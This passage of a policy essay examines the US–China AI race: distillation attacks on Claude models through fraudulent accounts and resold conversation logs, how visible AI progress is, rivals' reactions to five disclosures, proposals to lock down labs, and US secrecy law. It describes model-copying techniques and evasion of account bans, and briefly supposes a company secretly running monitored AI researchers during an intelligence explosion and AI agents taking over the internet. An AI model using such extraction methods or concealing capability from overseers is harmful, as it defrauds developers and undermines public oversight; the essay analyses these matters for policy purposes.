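Together these come to about 190 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to HEAL Security's *Anthropic Claude Under Large Scale Distillation Attacks By Chinese AI Labs*. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Other companies have given much smaller numbers, such as Google's figure of 100,000 queries to Gemini, cited in Uren (2026), *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

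Even perfect security for its weights would not protect Anthropic from this copying, which uses answers that the company sells. Banning accounts helps only partly. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. A rival can also avoid dealing with the developer. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resell access to Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade in conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

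A developer can make its model's answers less useful to imitators by hiding the reasoning the model produces before its final answer, which is the most valuable part of an exchange. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards on its Fable model also had some effect. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skill, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company because it thought their safeguards were weaker. One developer's defences may therefore only lead imitators to copy another developer's models.

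Not selling a model is the more reliable protection against distillation. Anthropic has not seen any attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Distillation can begin only once outsiders have access to a model, so the delay between training and deployment protects the developer from it. The delay does not prevent theft of weights, which can happen at any time after training, or theft of insights, which can happen even earlier.

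Distillation can also leak information to the company being copied. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. Without any spying, Anthropic thus received surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military facilities, as well as the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme.

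### How much rivals have gained by copying

The accusers have an interest in being believed. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and evidence of copying supports restrictions on them. The American government sees China as its main rival in AI. The Chinese embassy called the White House's earlier accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The accusations may still be true, and Anthropic's account is detailed enough that inventing it would be risky. But its figures come from its own records, which outsiders can't easily check.

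The American accounts also don't fully match. The agencies said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.ai's, which failed. The agencies may have had other evidence, or Anthropic may have left something out, but the claim about Moonshot is one of the most important in the advisory and needs better support.

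The agencies' claims about motive go further than the evidence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that their advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also inferred from the scale of the copying that it is a critical part of China's industrial policy. The scale shows that the companies find distillation useful, but not that the government planned it, since companies anywhere have a commercial reason to copy a better model. Elon Musk, for example, admitted under cross-examination that his American company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models.

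The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a rival learned. Most of Z.ai's 3.4 million were for cleaning up material it had already collected. Moonshot's relayed exchanges provided answers to its customers, whether or not the company also kept those answers for training. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its research from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That makes large gains plausible, but Anthropic ran the research itself and did not measure what any of the companies gained.

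American officials have disagreed about how good the copies are. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillation allowed foreign companies to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios reports that he doubted whether such models hold up in practice. In September CISA's acting director warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to MeriTalk. If Kratsios is right, copying makes rivals look closer to American companies than they are, which could mislead a government trying to judge its lead.

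CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot chose which results to advertise, but if the claim is true, it probably added something of its own, because a model that only imitates another rarely surpasses it.

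DeepSeek's success is just as hard to divide between copying and its own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute it partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so it could have done a lot of the work itself. Copying looked like a natural explanation because DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing power for its V3 model, but that figure covered just the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

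The earlier formula, T = (W − s)/e, shows why outsiders can't tell how much a rival copied from how fast it catches up. They see only the time it took, T. A rival that closed a 24-month gap in 12 months might have copied a year's worth of work and kept its effort the same, or copied nothing and doubled its effort. Better protection would have delayed the rival by a year in the first case and made no difference in the second.

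A clearer test would be to block distillation and see whether the accused companies slow down. American developers have begun trying to block it, but the accused companies would probably look for new ways to copy, and a slowdown would be hard to interpret if they were also short of chips.

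## How visible AI progress is, and how rivals have reacted to it

A developer that keeps quiet to avoid alarming a rival assumes that it can hide its progress and that the rival would spend more if it knew. The past ten years offer some evidence on both assumptions. Developers can apparently hide their capability level for months, though hiding it for longer looks difficult. Rivals do react to surprises, but often with complaints, talks or threats of sanctions, none of which helps them catch up.

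### Signs that outsiders can read

Training a leading AI model takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Anyone who buys satellite images can watch the American Stargate data centres being built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that states can spy on each other's AI projects fairly easily, because its strategy relies on each state being able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds.

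Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that computing power, chips and data centres are weak guides to progress because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. Analysts who watch only the hardware might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a powerful new model design because it required no new construction.

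| Sign | What an outsider can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | Roughly how much computing power a developer will have, often well in advance | Whether the computers train new models or serve customers |
| Chip purchases | How much a developer or state plans to expand | What the chips are for, and how efficiently the developer uses them |
| Hiring and researchers' public activity | Which problems the developer cares about | Whether the work succeeded |
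| Releases | What the developer could do some months ago | What it has built since |
| Leaks | That an unreleased model exists, and sometimes how it works | Whether the leak is genuine, and how good the model is |

Most of these signs show how hard a developer is trying, so outsiders can estimate that more easily than how far it has got. A leading developer can conceal a test score, but the sight of its enormous data centre may still alarm a rival.

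A project's purpose is also hard to determine. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive monitoring of a state's military and economic secrets. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would notice a rival approaching superintelligence in time to recognise the critical threshold.

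Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI progress more easily than the United States can monitor China's. American companies have weak security, whereas Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. A spy who gets into a company to copy its methods can also read its test results. One advantage for the United States is that leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights for anyone to study.

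Arnold's main example of a missed advance is R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, though DeepSeek had not been hiding. According to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect, and in 2024 he told a Chinese publication that he wanted to push the technological frontier. R1 shows that a government can overlook progress that nobody is concealing, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could hide from an intelligence agency already looking for it.

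### What stays inside the company

Releases are the clearest sign of capability, but they lag behind what companies have already built. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, which AI Frontiers published in August 2025, gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, a weaker model, and did not expect to release the stronger one for months.

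The public nevertheless knew about the stronger one, because OpenAI had announced its result. Anthropic likewise announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without offering it to the general public. Both companies withheld their model while advertising what it could do, which guards against distillation but does nothing to avoid alarming rivals. Companies have good reasons to advertise, since an impressive result attracts investors and staff, and a company that stays silent about its best model can look as if it has fallen behind.

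Those incentives could change once a model can do much of the work of AI researchers, because a company may then gain more by using it than by selling it to competitors. In 2025, AI was already generating over a quarter of Google's new code, and the company's engineers had an internal assistant trained on proprietary data. AI Frontiers predicts that the gap between internal and public models will widen as this continues, and that some important systems may never reach the public.

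Some people worry that a company could conceal an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they surpass people in almost everything. A small group of researchers might direct thousands of AI workers, so fewer people would know the secret. The company could monitor those AI workers completely and erase their memories. It would have built most of its data centres beforehand, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre is running AI researchers or a chatbot. An employee who raised the alarm might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do.

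The main objection to the idea that a company could hide its AI progress is that a company needing tens of billions of dollars has to show investors some results. However, it could keep selling older models or persuade a government to pay. It might also need customers to use its newest model in order to improve it. Foreign spies might discover the project anyway, and a large enough mismatch between a company's computing power and its public services would raise suspicion. Competitors working on the same problems could also make a sudden private leap less likely. These objections make a secret lasting several years seem unlikely, but an intelligence explosion might need only a few months.

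Hacks and accidental leaks can also reduce how long a secret lasts. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

### How much a few months of secrecy gain

The earlier formula can show what a temporary secret is worth. Suppose a rival has W months of work left at its present effort. The leader hides its capability for L months, after which the rival finds out and multiplies its effort by e. Leaving theft aside, the rival reaches parity after

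T = L + (W − L)/e

Had the leader disclosed its capability at once, the rival would have needed W/e months. Secrecy therefore gains

L(1 − 1/e)

months, which is always less than L. With 24 months of work left and a rival that doubles its effort, six months of secrecy postpones parity from 12 months to 15. If alarm raises the rival's effort by only a quarter, the same secrecy postpones parity from 19.2 months to 20.4.

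A company that hides a model for a few months before launching it can thus expect to gain weeks, or a few months at best. That time could still matter if the company used it for safety work. But the gain would shrink if a rival grew suspicious of the silence, as Flyorov did when American physicists stopped publishing.

### Five disclosures and what followed

*Winning Arms Races*, by Gwern, presents the most dramatic version of the second assumption, that rivals respond by racing. In its scenario, the United States publicly demonstrates artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Xi Jinping, China's leader, declares a national emergency, and China sets out to build its own within a year. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, so the best available test of this prediction is how rivals have reacted to smaller surprises.

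| What became public | Response in the rival country | Other likely causes | Extra catch-up spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's victories, 2016 and May 2017 | A national AI plan in July 2017 and a surge in start-up funding | Existing industrial policy and state funds | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Delays to Chinese chatbots, then looser rules | Export controls and a weak economy | Plausible, but the clearest changes were in regulation |
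| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Shock in American markets and government | A new administration with its own AI policy | Not established |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fear of cyberattacks, preparation for talks, and state support for Chinese developers | Fear of losing access to American models, and funding already under way | Probably some |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, and Kimi K3, July 2026 | Threats of sanctions and resistance to slowing down | An existing dispute over copying | Not established |

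### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

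CNAS (2017) relays a *New York Times* report in which two professors who advised the Chinese government said AlphaGo's games had spurred politicians to invest. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* compares Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Americans learned from Sputnik both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was a critical technology. If AlphaGo had the same effect in China, it changed how far behind leaders thought they were and also how much they valued the prize, a change that the patent-race models leave out.

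Chinese start-ups received 11% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, more than American start-ups received, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). The investor Kai-Fu Lee describes this surge as a response to the government's call. But the government's plan appeared more than halfway through 2017, so it can't explain investments made before then. AlphaGo's first victory or ordinary enthusiasm for a promising technology could explain some of them.

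Much of the system behind the plan already existed. The Chinese government had been setting up venture capital funds since 2005, with an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the plan redirected this system towards AI. The plan also fitted an industrial policy that had already produced strong companies in 5G mobile networks. Ke Jie's defeat probably came too late to be the plan's main cause, because two months is a short time to write a national plan from nothing.

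This is still the strongest of the five cases for the second assumption. Redirected money counts as catch-up effort even if the state spends no more in total. AlphaGo seems more likely to have made an existing plan larger and more urgent than to have started the mobilisation.

### ChatGPT and the export controls

Chinese leaders had thought their country was level with the United States in AI, or even ahead in some areas. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they saw that China had fallen behind. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese commentators asking why the breakthrough had not happened in China, given the plan of five years earlier.

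China's first official response slowed its own companies down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, explains in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out how to approve them. The draft rules of April 2023 required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. After academics objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied, the government softened the rules in July. It also postponed a national AI law and gave its economic planning agency more influence over AI policy.

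These later changes look like an attempt to catch up, but ChatGPT wasn't the only reason for them. In October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, calls the controls and ChatGPT's release, which came a month apart, earthquakes. The controls did modest damage at first, because China had stockpiled chips and Nvidia soon designed new ones that complied with the rules. But in late 2022 they looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI. China's economy was also in trouble, with growth falling to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reaching 21.3% the following June.

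The details of the response help a little to separate these causes. Export controls give a government a reason to build its own chips, but they don't explain why it would rewrite rules for chatbots. ChatGPT explains why those rules existed, and the weak economy helps to explain why officials relaxed them. These details don't show how much Chinese companies would have spent without ChatGPT. A popular new product gives companies a reason to make their own version even if they have no interest in a race between states.

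### DeepSeek R1 and the United States

R1 reversed the roles by showing the United States that China was close. Williams writes that narratives of American leadership in AI collapsed. R1 also shocked financial markets and made American officials doubt their view of Chinese progress.

It is much harder to find spending that R1 caused. American companies were already competing with each other and had customers to serve. Donald Trump took office the same month, and his administration would have written its own AI policy anyway. It published a plan explicitly aimed at American dominance in July 2025, but by then R1 was one influence among many. If anything, R1 seemed to show that a developer could do more with less computing power, which might have led investors to spend less.

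The most lasting effect may have been on American fears. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington still feel the "DeepSeek shock". Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people continue to suspect that China has some secret advantage that benchmarks miss.

R1 also changed policy in China, where leaders gained confidence. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. But venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Singer (2025) notes in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that officials launched the AI+ initiative, which promotes AI throughout the economy, in December 2024. That was before DeepSeek became famous, so the initiative was not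 a response to R1.

A government can also react to a rival's stated intentions. In July 2025, days after the United States published its AI action plan, China published its own global plan and proposed a new international organisation for AI. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) reports a suggestion that Trump's approach could push Beijing to pursue self-reliance harder. No new model was involved, so keeping capabilities secret would have made no difference.

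### Claude Mythos and China

Some Chinese officials compared Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws in software, to a nuclear weapon, according to Mint's *The brains who powered China's surprising AI leap*. Beijing is now supporting Chinese developers through a national fund and making it easier for start-ups to sell shares to the public. Nearly half of all equity investment in China in the first half of 2026 went into AI, most of it from government-backed funds, according to an association of state-owned investors.

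This is weak evidence of the response that secrecy is supposed to prevent, because about half of that six-month period came before Mythos appeared in April. The figure is also a share of investment, so it doesn't show how much the total changed. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed its shares in January, and by late June they had risen by around 2,000%. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributes the rise to government support for AI adoption, plans for easier listing rules and the reception of Zhipu's own latest model. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, but CNA links this to rising costs and a reported plan to design its own chip.

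Chinese developers were also already moving fast. The same article on China's AI leap, published in Hindustan Times, calls the country's AI push "nothing sudden" and traces it through decades of university research. In August, Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.3 model matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. If that is even roughly true, most of the work must have started before the Mythos announcement could have produced new money, chips and staff. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) highlights the fierce domestic competition between Chinese companies, which would have driven much of this work even without an American rival.

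Beijing's stated concern was access as much as capability. Chinese officials knew that Washington could stop foreigners from using the best American models. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that officials feared Mythos as an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it for normal purposes. A country that expects to lose access to foreign models has reason to fund its own, even if it thinks its own are only slightly worse. A policy meant to prevent copying may therefore have contributed to the alarm.

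The same officials planned no immediate action against American AI companies, but they were preparing responses in case the United States penalised Chinese ones. They wanted a "win-win" approach to talks before Xi met Trump in September. A government can respond to danger with cyber defence and diplomacy without trying harder to catch up. The national fund does add to the effort to catch up, but nobody has shown how much of its money was a response to Mythos.

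Mythos arguably alarmed Washington more. ChinaTalk describes how an administration that had favoured light regulation ended up with something close to compulsory government approval for new leading models. Apart from any concern about foreign rivals, a developer may therefore have a reason to conceal its progress because it may fear that its own government will restrict or take over its work.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Washington

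Two Chinese models weakened American confidence in the summer of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, seemed able to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at tasks that require a model to act on its own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July. The Wire China reports that within a day the model had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard.

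Aqib Zakaria, a writer at ChinaTalk, said in its *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in the American AI community was now a little afraid. Before these releases, he said, the United States had appeared to be pulling further ahead. The new models therefore changed beliefs about the gap, which secrecy about capability level would aim to prevent.

On 21 July, five days after Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on theft. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated system for copying Fable. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a debate about sanctions, bans and the price advantages of Chinese models. The release of Kimi K3 clearly set off this round of accusations, but the dispute over distillation was already months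 old. American companies also had strong commercial reasons to spend on AI, so any increase in their spending that summer would be difficult to attribute to Kimi K3.

The main effect of alarm may have been to make the United States less willing to slow down. When Trump discussed possible new controls on AI on 29 July, he said he didn't want restrictions that would leave the country second to China. A White House spokesperson promised to "widen the gap". In September, after Amodei called for pacing, Trump said that efforts to slow AI could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If a country would have paused but carries on because of a rival, its effort is higher than it would otherwise have been, even if its budget doesn't grow. But Trump had favoured light regulation long before Kimi K3,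 so he may have used the Chinese models as an argument for a decision he would have made anyway.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was also indirect. He had predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. KPBS reports that the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a veiled call to "contain" China and called it a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and said all parties should work together on AI.

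### Whether secrecy would have calmed anyone

Qian doubts that Americans' alarm depends on the measured gap at all. She argues that people who worry about losing to China treat Chinese ambitions as achievements and single successes as typical of the whole country. She says they want a larger lead but can't say how large would be enough. If she is right, a Chinese company would do little to calm American observers by hiding its best model, because they would imagine one anyway. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that China might well be keeping very good models private, and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

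Kreps and colleagues disagree about what follows from this kind of fear. Kreps thinks uncertainty about rivals is the main danger and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competition encourages developers to neglect safety. Mueller observes that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true.

None of the five cases shows what would have happened if the developer had stayed silent. Outsiders learned of the achievement in each one, so there is no comparable case in which an achievement stayed secret and the rival carried on as before. The cases are also famous because they caused a shock. Many other model releases drew little reaction, and a fair test would have to count those too. Even a perfect record of rivals' spending after a disclosure wouldn't show what silence would have changed, since the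 developer might otherwise have announced the same capability three months later.

The closest comparison is China between 2020 and late 2022, when leaders believed that Chinese companies had largely caught up and disciplined them. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and imposed new rules on recommendation algorithms. After ChatGPT's release convinced leaders that China was still behind, the government relaxed some of its controls. The Carnegie Endowment finds that, throughout Chinese AI policy since 2017, leaders have favoured growth when they felt technologically weak and control when they felt strong.

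That pattern is the best evidence from the history of AI that a rival unaware of its weakness will make less effort. The pattern could have other causes, though, because the Chinese economy was strong during the crackdown and weak afterwards, and the export controls arrived at almost the same time as ChatGPT. American secrecy did not cause the mistaken belief, since OpenAI had been publishing papers about its language models for years and Chinese researchers could read them. Political leaders seem to have grasped what those papers meant only when the public began using the product, much as Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. So whoever leads in AI may be able to publish a good deal without alarming a rival government, but will probably alarm it by launching something that everyone can see working.

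## Proposals to classify or lock down AI companies

The main proposals to lock down AI companies call for stronger protection of weights and methods that a rival could copy. They contain much less about how China would react to learning about American progress, although a product launch may alarm a rival government more than any research paper. Some of the measures would also hide results, as would some of the laws that a government could use to impose them.

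### What the proposals want to protect

*Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs" that names two assets to protect, model weights and "algorithmic secrets". Aschenbrenner thought stolen weights mattered little at the time, because GPT-4 would not do much for China without the methods used to build it. He expected weights to matter enormously once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then automate its own research and wipe out the American lead. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner, because companies were already working on the ideas that later systems would use.

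He estimates that American export controls on chips raise computing costs for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, and that better methods make computing about three times as effective each year. A year of leaked methods would therefore cancel out the controls. His figure for yearly progress is close to the measured rate for 2012 to 2023, but the comparison assumes that every new method leaks and that the rival can use it immediately.

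Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check this. He expected Chinese developers to get stuck without those breakthroughs, yet DeepSeek released R1 only seven months after his prediction, and it is unclear from public evidence how much of R1 was copied.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) warn of sabotage as well as theft. They run Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the security risks of AI, and they interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals and staff at leading AI companies. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Insiders told them that states regularly stole leading models' weights. If that is true, the lack of any publicly confirmed theft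 is very weak evidence that none has happened. But the sources are anonymous, and employees who worry about security may mistake weak defences for a break-in.

Saboteurs need to know where a project's data centres are and how they function, so hiding this information protects the project even if it has no secrets worth copying. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), an article in War on the Rocks, cites Gladstone's finding that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. Arnold, the political scientist who doubted that outsiders can judge AI progress from hardware, wants the government to treat leading AI companies more like private nuclear facilities than like drug companies.

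Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is mainly about chips and models' answers. It argues that Chinese companies have talented researchers but too little computing power, and that they stay close to American companies by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these routes. Anthropic would benefit commercially from most of the policies it recommends.

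The best-known proposal has the least to do with secrecy. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China. Harris and Harris cite this as one of the growing calls for government involvement. To speed up development, the Commission wanted Congress to offer AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority. It asked Congress for the money publicly, whereas Groves had hidden the Manhattan Project's budget from Congress.

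### How far the lockdown would go

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could quickly match the security of trading firms that keep their strategies secret, even though an employee could give those strategies away in an hour's conversation. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works, so the company could vet and monitor them closely.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think a private crash programme to improve security would stop a determined state. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the model weights if it made the theft its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner would therefore cut data centres, including those that serve customers, off from the internet and guard them like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances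 and would work in shielded rooms. Running any code would need approval from several people, and staff would have less freedom to leave their jobs.

He accepts that this would slow research down, but argues that working at 90% of the present pace is better than having everything stolen. A single company can't easily accept this slowdown alone, because it would fall behind its American competitors, so he wants all the American companies to accept the same restrictions.

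Whether a lockdown is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the work. Over two years, a company working at 90% of its former speed loses 2.4 months of progress. If theft would have saved the rival 12 months, as in the earlier example, a lockdown that prevented it would be worthwhile if it slowed the work by less than 50%. If the lockdown only halved the chance of an otherwise certain theft, the limit would be 25%. Nobody has measured how much clearances, shielded rooms and separate teams would slow AI research, and it may be by more than 10%.

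Harris and Harris propose building a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because they doubt anyone can add it later. Chinese factories make many of the components, and moving that production to the United States would take years. The project would also have a chain of command for very powerful AI and try to disrupt similar projects abroad.

Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary and proposes three tiers instead:

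- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from a minimal duty to disclose information.
- Developers of intermediate models would have to carry out safety evaluations and be open about their work, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models and the methods for building them would become state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

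The middle tier separates the two reasons for secrecy more clearly than anything else in these proposals, because it protects what a thief could use but still allows developers to publish how capable a model is. The top tier separates them less clearly, since officials may treat a model's test scores as secret if the model itself is a state secret. Anyone who learned that a model had moved into the top tier would also learn roughly what it could do, because Arnold would set the thresholds by abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making.

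Anthropic asks for much less secrecy. It wants tighter chip controls, a law stating clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, and permission for American companies to share information about these attacks. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad, which the government couldn't do while hiding what the models can do.

### How the proposals expect China to react

Aschenbrenner comes closest to arguing for secrecy to avoid alarming rivals. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning it had not yet grasped how much artificial general intelligence would matter. He calls this a saving grace because China was not yet using its most extreme methods of espionage. He doesn't recommend trying to prolong China's lack of awareness. He expects China to realise the importance of AI within a few years whatever the United States does, and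 wants security to improve faster than Chinese spying.

He also doesn't consider whether a lockdown would hasten that realisation. If armed guards and clearances appeared at AI companies, Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion that Flyorov drew from the empty journals. That could matter a great deal if they might otherwise have taken several more years to reach it, but little if they were about to reach it anyway.

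Ten months later, Harris and Harris thought the race had already begun. They point to Chinese infrastructure investments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for differences in prices, which they say could be the first decisive step towards a national strategy. But infrastructure spending can serve many purposes, and the Chinese reactions to AlphaGo and ChatGPT show how hard it is to infer a national strategy from it. The project they propose could also provoke a stronger response, because a rival that discovered an American plan to disrupt its research would have more to fear than falling behind. The published report blacks out a passage about these disruptive capabilities and randomises the length of the gaps. Readers in Beijing can't tell what the passage says, but they can tell from the rest of the report that Harris and Harris want the United States to interfere with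 Chinese projects.

Arnold does not discuss how China would respond to tighter security. He treats Chinese espionage as already under way, and therefore not something an announcement could start.

A related worry is that export controls push China to build its own chips faster. Anthropic replies that China began its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls, and cites an analysis suggesting that Huawei's chips will provide 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The earlier start shows that the controls did not create the Chinese effort, but they could still have enlarged it. The forecast is a better argument because it shows that the effort isn't succeeding yet. Even if the controls led China to spend more, that matters little if the spending produces few extra chips.

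Anthropic publicizes the gap between American and Chinese AI rather than playing it down to keep China calm. The paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents this reaction as a sign of American strength and argues that a large lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. This argument fits the patent-race models if China is far behind, but not if it is close.

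### What American law can hide

American officials have four main legal tools for keeping technical information secret, and none of them fits a private AI company well.

Classification is the broadest proposal. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it or controls it, and if they expect its disclosure to damage national security. A model that a company trains with its own money normally doesn't meet these conditions. The government could make the work eligible for classification by paying for it under a classified contract. It could then keep everything secret, from the model's weights to the project's existence.

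The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further by making information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel "restricted data" from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban. The Act covers AI only where a model's answers, or a test of them, contain nuclear secrets. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI methods secret as soon as someone develops them.

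Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can refuse a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The orders last a year and are renewable. They work through patent applications, and AI companies can protect their best methods by not filing any. The orders also can't hide how capable a model is, because a test score is not an invention.

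Export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The controls generally don't cover public information. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

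| Legal tool | Existence of a project | Capability level | Methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes, for government work | Yes, for government work and the government's own tests | Yes, for government work | Yes, for government work |
| Restricted data | Only where it reveals nuclear secrets | Only for nuclear weapons | Only for nuclear weapons | Perhaps, if a model contains nuclear secrets |
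| Invention secrecy order | No | No | Only in a patent application | No |
| Export controls | No | No | From foreigners, if unpublished | From foreigners, if unpublished |

Only classification gives the government a general way to hide how capable a model is, but it doesn't stop a company from announcing its own results. The other tools apply mostly to information that someone could copy.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

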